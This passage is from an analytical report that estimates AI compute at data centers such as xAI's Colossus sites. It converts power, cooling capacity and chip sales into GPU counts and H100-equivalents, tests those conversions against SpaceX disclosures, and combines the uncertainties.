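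Such guesses can be checked against total sales. Cottier and Bye note that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the 105,000 they assign to Horinger would be about 12% of those sold. A guess that required most of the 910Cs ever sold would almost certainly have been wrong.

### When an owner replaces old chips

A site's computing power can rise without any change in its power capacity. The 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 need 278 MW of IT power. In a hypothetical replacement within that limit, the totals would be:

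| Chips on 278 MW | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| GB200 | 133,000–139,000 | 337,000–351,000 |
| Rubin, maximum setting | 77,000–80,000 | 685,000–706,000 |

With Rubins, the site would have 60% fewer accelerators but about 3.5 times the computing power. An operator may not get the full gain in an existing building, because the newer racks need liquid cooling and each draws much more power. If the building can't cool them, some of its power capacity will go unused.

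Chip replacement is hard to see from outside because the substation and generators stay the same. An estimate that infers the chip generation from the data center's opening date would be too low until the owner announced the change or someone noticed the new cooling equipment.

Adding up chip sales has the opposite problem. Epoch AI cautions that its sales data count all the chips companies have bought, including old ones that may no longer be running. The retired H100s would stay in the total after the Rubins replaced them, unless the analyst removed them or learned that the owner had moved them to another site.

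### Announcements for 2028

An announcement of 1 GW for 2028 commits the company, at most, to a gigawatt. The number of H100e depends on chips that may not be on sale yet. For 1 GW of IT power, the possibilities include:

| Assumed chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| GB300 | 1.1 million |
| Rubin, maximum setting | about 2.5 million |
| Two years of improvement after Rubin, at 27% a year | 4.0–4.1 million |
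| Two years of improvement after Rubin, at 40% a year | 4.8–5.0 million |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. Epoch AI's own projections imply different chip efficiencies at different sites. Epoch AI expects the third building at Colossus 2 to add 712,000 H100e for 585 MW in February 2027, or about 1,220 per megawatt, which implies Blackwell chips. If xAI installed Rubins instead, the building would have more than 1.4 million H100e. The July 2028 projection for Omaha implies chips as efficient as those in the last row of the table.

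Rubin is the safest assumption for an Nvidia-based site that opens early in 2028. With a lag of one quarter, the site would hold chips sold in late 2027. Feynman isn't due until 2028, and Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have also been delayed to that year. Assuming the newest chip on a maker's roadmap would mean assuming that the chip ships on time and that the buyer is among the first to receive it. It is better to give the power figure first and then a separate compute estimate for each plausible chip.

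### What peak FLOP/s leaves out

Real programs don't reach the speed listed on a chip's data sheet. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 700–750 trillion 16-bit operations per second when multiplying large matrices, 71–76% of their peak. Complete training runs reach a smaller share of peak because chips also wait for data from memory and from each other.

The gap between theoretical peak and achieved performance can differ between chipmakers, which would make H100e misleading. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's theoretical peak and conclude that the 910C achieves about 593 trillion operations per second, or 79% of its own peak. But if DeepSeek compared it with what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C achieves 420–450 trillion, or 56–60% of its peak. Huawei's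 software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, matters most when a model is generating text. It has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Bandwidth rose from 3.3 terabytes per second on the H100 to 22 on Rubin. Per watt of IT power, it rose to 2.6 times the H100's level, compared with 3.4 to 3.5 times for 8-bit operations. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much power per operation as the GB200 rack, but only 1.9 times as much per unit of bandwidth.

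*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index of the capacity to run models, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks in many steps, and each step adds to the text the model has to process. Each unit of peak computing power sold became about 1.8 times as useful for this work on average, a gain that an estimate in H100e would miss.

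Nvidia claims much larger improvements. According to Epoch AI, it advertises 5.4 times the performance per megawatt for Rubin compared with Blackwell. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from Rubin as from the GB300 when running coding agents. Higher peak speed alone can't explain either figure, since Rubin has only about 2.2 times the GB300's 8-bit FLOP/s per watt and 1.7 to 1.8 times its memory bandwidth per watt. Better software and faster links between chips may explain part of the rest, and "up to" suggests that Nvidia chose conditions in which the older system performs badly. Multiplying a GB300 site's FLOP/s per megawatt by 30 to estimate a Rubin site's would overstate the Rubin site's figure about 13-fold.

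## Testing the conversion against known chip counts

Analysts can check the conversion only where someone has disclosed both the power and the number of chips, as at Abilene and Meta's 83,000-GPU site. Colossus 2 in Memphis allows a closer check because xAI has listed the chips and megawatts for each cluster, and outsiders had published estimates before xAI released those figures.

### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

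xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025. By August 22 it had 119 air-cooled chillers on site, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. SemiAnalysis took these to provide roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200-generation GPUs.

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. Elon Musk claimed in January that it had already reached a gigawatt, a figure based on 550,000 Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI answered on January 19 that the site was running but "likely won't reach 1 GW of power until May". The site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwells at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) put the cooling at 350 MW.

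At 2,083 watts of IT power each, 550,000 GB200-generation GPUs would need 1,146 MW, more than three times what the site could cool. At 1,833 watts of server power each, they would need 1,008 MW, which is close to Musk's gigawatt. He was probably quoting the rated server power of the GPUs xAI planned to install. The facility power for that many GPUs would be about 1.6 GW.

Epoch AI has since dated the site's growth from satellite images and company disclosures:

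| Date | State of the site | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | – | – |
| October 19, 2025 | turbines and batteries look finished | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| January 13, 2026 | first array of dry-cooling fans almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | first array running, second about half complete | 490 MW | 556,000 |
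| June 15, 2026 | cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

With a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power rose from 686 MW in early April to 1,324 MW in mid-June. It passed a gigawatt between those dates, which fits the forecast of May. Musk seems to have used server power instead, and by that measure the site was still short of a gigawatt in June, with about 830 MW and 440,000 GPUs.

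The January figures also show that cooling can be installed well before the chips are running. Treating the 350 MW of cooling as IT power would have given an estimate of 168,000 GPUs. On Epoch AI's timeline, only the first 110,000 were running, so the estimate would have been 53% too high.

### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, lists three finished clusters in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with a GPU count and a "compute power" figure for each. The table compares the compute power figures with predictions from the per-GPU wattages in the section on all-in watts.

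| Cluster | Disclosed power | Predicted server power | Predicted IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s (Colossus 1) | 130 MW | 128 MW | 139 MW |
| 110,000 GB200s (Colossus 2) | 210 MW | 202 MW | 220–229 MW |
| 110,000 GB300s (Colossus 2) | 220 MW | 217 MW | 248 MW |

The server-power predictions are low by 2%, 4% and 1%. This match supports reading "compute power" as server power, as Epoch AI also does. SpaceX's remark that its two Colossus sites have "additional power capacity available for data center operations" supports this reading too, because it suggests that the figure leaves out cooling.

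The wording alone doesn't settle it, however. The filing's glossary defines "compute" as infrastructure that includes networking and storage, which would point to IT power, and it has no entry for "compute power". The numbers are better evidence, but they are rounded. If SpaceX rounded both the GPUs and the megawatts to the nearest ten (thousand GPUs or MW), the true power per GPU could lie anywhere in these ranges:

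| GPU | Range allowed by rounding | Server power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,190–1,421 W | 1,275 W | 1,389 W |
| GB200 | 1,783–2,048 W | 1,833 W | 2,000–2,083 W |
| GB300 | 1,870–2,143 W | 1,972 W | 2,250 W |

Either reading is possible for the H100 and the GB200. Only the GB300 cluster distinguishes between the two readings, because its IT power would be well above the range. Even with Vertiv's IT overhead of 1.11 instead of 1.14, a GB300 would need 2,189 watts, which is still too much.

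Rounding could also explain all three misses. The largest, 8 MW for the GB200s, would disappear if xAI had installed 114,500 GPUs and SpaceX had rounded the number down. Or SpaceX may count a few of the network switches, which would put every figure slightly above server power, as observed.

Misreading which kind of power the 210 MW refers to would cause a larger error than any of these misses. An analyst who took it for IT power would estimate 101,000 GPUs, or 8% too few, and one who took it for facility power would estimate 72,000, or 35% too few.

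### What the filing confirms

The comparison supports using the official rack rating of 132 kilowatts. The 210 MW works out to 137 kilowatts for each rack of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 123.6 kilowatts, based on the rack's parts, would give only 189 MW, which is 10% too low.

It also supports using a separate server overhead for each generation. Multiplying every chip's TDP by the GB200's factor of 1.53 gives:

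| GPU | TDP × 1.53 × number of GPUs | Disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 107 MW | 130 MW | −18% |
| GB200 | 202 MW | 210 MW | −4% |
| GB300 | 236 MW | 220 MW | +7% |

The errors run from too low for the oldest chip to too high for the newest, in line with the falling server overhead.

The filing doesn't confirm how much electricity the clusters draw, because SpaceX may have calculated its megawatts by multiplying the number of GPUs by Nvidia's rack ratings. In that case, the close match shows only that an outside analyst and SpaceX did the same multiplication. A meter reading would be a stronger test, and it would probably be lower than the rating.

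Epoch AI's figures of 239, 490 and 946 MW do not test the filing either. They are SpaceX's figures of 210, 430 and 830 MW multiplied by the standard IT overhead of 1.14. The 830 MW covers the two finished clusters and a further phase. SpaceX expected that phase to have at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW.

### Estimates from cooling and turbines

A better test is to estimate the number of GPUs from the site's equipment without already knowing it. SemiAnalysis came closest to doing this when it estimated 110,000 GB200s from 119 chillers. SpaceX gave the same GPU count about nine months later.

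The exact match is partly luck. Dividing 200 MW by 110,000 GPUs gives 1,818 watts per GPU, which is about the power of the server alone. Cooling also has to remove heat from switches and storage, and at 2,083 watts per GPU the same chillers would have supported only 96,000 GPUs, still within 13% of the true number.

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power, and from the gas turbines that it could support about 900 MW. These are 10% and 5% below the 946 MW implied by the chips. If an analyst had only these two estimates and knew that the GPUs were Blackwells, the conversion would have given:

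| Starting point | GPUs, if all GB300 | GPUs, if all GB200 | Error against 440,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, 850 MW | 378,000 | 408,000 | −14% to −7% |
| Turbines, 900 MW | 400,000 | 432,000 | −9% to −2% |

Both results are well within the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for an unfamiliar site. But Epoch AI had already read the filing and knew which number to expect, which could have influenced the many small choices analysts make when counting fans. SemiAnalysis's August estimate is therefore stronger evidence.

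Construction is fast enough to make any image-based estimate out of date within months. SpaceX reports that xAI brought the first GB200 cluster online in 91 days and the GB300 cluster in 64. Epoch AI's January and April entries for the site are 83 days apart. At that pace, xAI could add 110,000 GPUs between two entries, and an accurate estimate could be half the true value three months later.

### Nameplate compute

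SpaceX now reports a company-wide figure it calls "nameplate compute". Bavto (2026) gives 400 MW for the second quarter of 2025 and 1.0 GW for the first quarter of 2026. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports 1.4 GW at the end of the second quarter. The table compares these figures with the server power of the GPUs known to be at the two Colossus sites. For Colossus 1, it uses the mix from Robonomics's *SpaceX*: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, with the GB200s arriving in July 2025.

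| Quarter | Nameplate compute | Server power of known GPUs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 400 MW | 255 MW | 145 MW |
| Q1 2026 | 1,000 MW | 740 MW | 260 MW |
| Q2 2026 | 1,400 MW | 1,140 MW | 260 MW |

The 400 MW increase in the second quarter of 2026 matches the expansion SpaceX had announced for Colossus 2. This is some evidence that the expansion went online about when Epoch AI thinks it did.

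The totals fit less well. If the watts per GPU were too low, the difference should have grown with the total, but it stayed at 260 MW while the total rose by 40%. SpaceX more likely counts equipment that is missing from the public lists of GPUs. Its AI business includes the social network X, whose servers might be some of this unlisted equipment. However, the filing attributes about 1.0 GW to Colossus 1 and 2 alone, so part of the unlisted equipment is probably at those sites. If nameplate compute means IT power rather than server power, the differences shrink to between 114 and 170 MW.

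A company total can also give nearly the right number of chips but overstate their computing power. An analyst who assumed that all 1.4 GW was server power for GB300s would get 710,000 GPUs, only 6% more than the 670,000 known ones. Counting the unlisted equipment's power as server power raises the estimate, while ignoring the lower power of the older H100s reduces it by roughly the same amount. The same assumption would give 1.8 million H100e, 29% more than the 1.39 million that Epoch AI lists for the two sites.

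SpaceX gives separate figures for nameplate compute and for power and cooling. It expected to exceed 2 GW of nameplate compute by the end of 2026, while Musk named a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or close to 15 GW with delays. If the 20 GW is facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, filling it would take about 4 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or two-thirds of the 5.9 million chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. A target that needs so many GPUs is a poor basis for estimating chip counts, even though Musk told investors that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027.

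### A second site: Colossus 1

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and said it had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI lists 340 MW of IT power, based on earlier reports that add up to 230,000 GPUs, and considers the two sets of figures roughly consistent.

This is a weaker test than the filing. The chip mix above needs about 310 MW of server power or 340 MW of IT power, and "more than 300 MW" fits both. Anthropic's wording would contradict only an estimate below 300 MW.

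Colossus 1 shows how estimates based on cooling equipment can be misleading. By February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the site's air-cooled chillers and relied on cooling towers alone, but Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and compute stayed the same. An analyst who added up both kinds of cooling before that date would have counted some capacity twice, which may partly explain why cooling-based estimates for the site ranged from 200 to 500 MW.

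### The world total from chip sales

For the whole world, analysts can run the conversion in the other direction, from chips to power. Epoch AI took the number of each type of chip that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022, multiplied it by the chip's TDP and added everything up. It then multiplied the sum by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure:

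**Σ (chips sold × TDP) × 2.5 ≈ 30 GW of facility power at the end of 2025**

That is about the peak demand of New York State. Dividing by 2.5 again shows that the chips alone account for about 12 GW.

The multiplier is the GB200's 2.44, rounded up. Epoch AI applies it to every chip, although most of those sold by 2025 were of other types. The total changes noticeably if one chooses a different case as typical:

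| Typical case | Facility power ÷ TDP | World total |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, peak PUE 1.4 | 2.77 | 33 GW |
| GB200s, peak PUE 1.4 | 2.44 | 29 GW |
| GB300s, peak PUE 1.4 | 2.25 | 27 GW |
| GB200s in a hyperscaler's own building, peak PUE 1.2 | 2.09 | 25 GW |

The true mix contains some of each, so 25–33 GW is a reasonable range for this input alone. The number of chips sold is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports whose periods don't always match calendar quarters, and for the last quarter of 2025 it extrapolated Nvidia, Google and AMD sales from their earlier growth. It leaves out smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, but doesn't think they would change the result much.

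The chips would need 30 GW if all of them were installed and running at full power at once, but some weren't installed yet. If the total doubled during 2025, which is only an assumption for illustration, chips sold in the last quarter would account for about 16% of it, or 5 GW. With Epoch AI's usual lag of one quarter between sale and use, installed chips would have needed about 25 GW.

Owners had also retired some of the chips. This probably matters little for 2025, because sales had grown so fast that chips from 2022 were a small part of the total. It will matter more as companies replace the H100s they bought in 2023 and 2024.

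### Comparison with data-center sites

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had a combined capacity of 20.4 GW in July 2026, less than the 30 GW derived from chip sales for half a year earlier. Most of the difference comes from incomplete coverage. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database omits many sites below 100 MW and most that opened before 2024.

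Dividing the site total of 20.4 GW by this 46% share would give 44 GW for July 2026, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. The chip-sales total for the same month should be somewhat over 40 GW. With the 2.5 multiplier, Nvidia's expected 2026 sales would need about 22 GW of facility power, so half a year of sales adds about 11 GW to the 30 GW, before counting the other makers.

The close agreement proves very little, because Epoch AI calculated the 46% by comparing the compute in its site database with the compute in its sales data. Scaling up by that percentage therefore leads back to the sales data, and any error there would appear in both totals. The comparison does test whether the sites and the sold chips have a similar amount of computing per watt.

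Even that test is loose, because the 46% coverage figure is a share of computing capacity, not electrical power. The database consists mainly of newer sites, which get more computing from each watt, so it probably covers less than 46% of the world's AI power, and the scaled-up total should be higher than 44 GW. If the 20.4 GW is IT power, the facility power of those sites would also be higher, at 24–29 GW.

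The site database is more useful as a lower limit. The chip-sales total for mid-2026 should be at least the combined power of the 99 sites, so a total of 15 GW would have meant that either the sales figures or the sites' power estimates were wrong. The actual total is well above the limit.

### Comparison with electricity use

The IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for all data centers in 2025 does not come from Epoch AI's data, so it is more independent. The estimate includes the ordinary servers behind websites, company software and storage.

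For a comparison, an analyst has to turn the 30 GW from chip sales into a year's electricity use:

| Assumption | Electricity in 2025 | Share of 485 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW all year, at 60–80% of capacity | 158–210 TWh | 33–43% |
| Total doubles during the year | 114–152 TWh | 23–31% |
| Same, with chips installed one quarter after sale | 96–128 TWh | 20–26% |

Under the last and most realistic assumptions, AI used a fifth to a quarter of data-center electricity, and other computing used the rest. If much of the AI equipment ran inference at the low utilization that Smith and colleagues assume, AI's share would be even smaller.

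These shares are plausible, but the test would catch only a very large error. To use all 485 TWh, AI chips would have needed an average capacity of 69–92 GW over the year. The electricity figures rule out a world total several times higher than Epoch AI's, but they can't distinguish 20 GW from 40 GW. Measuring AI servers' electricity use separately would make the test much more precise.

### Combining the errors

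The uncertainty in a single site's compute estimate comes mainly from three inputs: IT power, watts per accelerator, and computing power per watt, which depends on the type of chip installed. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For watts per accelerator, a factor of 1.15 is a reasonable assumption because it covers the errors of 1–4% for the SpaceX filing, 2% at Abilene and 14% at Meta's site, where the operator lowered the GPUs' power limits. For computing power per watt, this calculation uses an assumed factor of 1.5.

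Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel others, and the squares of the logarithms add:

**Combined factor = exp √[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.15)² + (ln 1.5)²] = 1.72**

| Input | Factor | Squared logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 | 0.113 | 38% |
| Watts per accelerator | 1.15 | 0.020 | 7% |
| Chip type | 1.5 | 0.164 | 55% |
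| Combined | 1.72 | 0.297 | 100% |

For a site with an estimated 100 MW of IT power and probably GB200-generation GPUs, the best estimate is about 120,000 H100e, with a range of 70,000 to 207,000. This is an 80% range only if the two assumed factors are also 80% ranges, and nobody has measured how often the true values fall within them. If all three errors went in the same direction, they would combine to a factor of 2.4.

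Better data on chip type would improve the estimate for an unfamiliar site the most. Knowing the chip type exactly would cut the combined factor from 1.72 to 1.44, compared with 1.54 for knowing the exact IT power and 1.69 for knowing the exact watts per accelerator. More precise work on server and network overheads would therefore help very little compared with a single sentence from the owner about which chips it installed.

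The factor of 1.5 may be too small when a new generation of chips arrives. For example, Epoch AI's February 2027 projection for the third building at Colossus 2 implies Blackwell GPUs, but Fortune reported in August 2026 that Musk said SpaceX would build its AI computing platform exclusively on Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. If that includes the third building, the same power would provide about twice the projected H100e. Using a factor of 2 for chip type raises the combined factor to 2.2.

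The power for that building is also uncertain. Epoch AI projects that the whole site will have 1,531 MW of IT power by then but only about 1,390 MW of cooling, and assumes that xAI could make up the difference with mobile coolers.

### Where the errors are not independent

An analyst who assumes the wrong chip gets both the watts per accelerator and the speed wrong. If they mistake a site full of Rubins at the maximum setting for a GB200 site, they count about 1.7 times the true number of GPUs but give each one less than a third of its true speed, so their estimate of computing power is about half the true value. The chip-type factor should therefore apply to computing power per watt, and the watts-per-accelerator factor should cover only uncertainty about overheads and power limits. Applying a chip-type error to both the number of GPUs and their speed would count it twice and ignore that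 the errors in number and speed partly cancel.

The factor of 1.4 doesn't apply at sites like Colossus 2, where Epoch AI calculated the IT power from a known number of chips. Converting that power back into chips just returns the original number.

A wrong opening date can distort both the power count and the assumed chip generation. If an analyst thinks a building opened six months before it did, they count power that wasn't yet in use, which makes the current estimate too high. They may also assign the building an older generation of chips, which makes later estimates too low.

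The three factors also assume that the site is full. In January 2026, Colossus 2's cooling capacity was 1.46 times the IT power of its running chips. This assumption can only make the estimate too high, because a site can't run more chips than it can cool, at least not for long. For a new site, it is therefore better to estimate separately how much of the equipment is running than to widen the range in both directions.

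Whether errors are independent matters most when analysts add up many sites. If 25 equal-sized sites had independent errors of a factor of 1.72 each, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would be accurate to within roughly a factor of 1.12. But if the analyst guessed the same wrong chip generation for every site, that part of the error wouldn't shrink, and the total would still be off by a factor of about 1.5. Errors from a biased cooling model or a default peak PUE that is too high wouldn't shrink either.

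Comparing against chip sales can catch such shared errors, because sales figures come from financial reports rather than from counting fans. This check is weaker for xAI and Amazon, because Epoch AI's estimates of the chips they own draw on the same site data.
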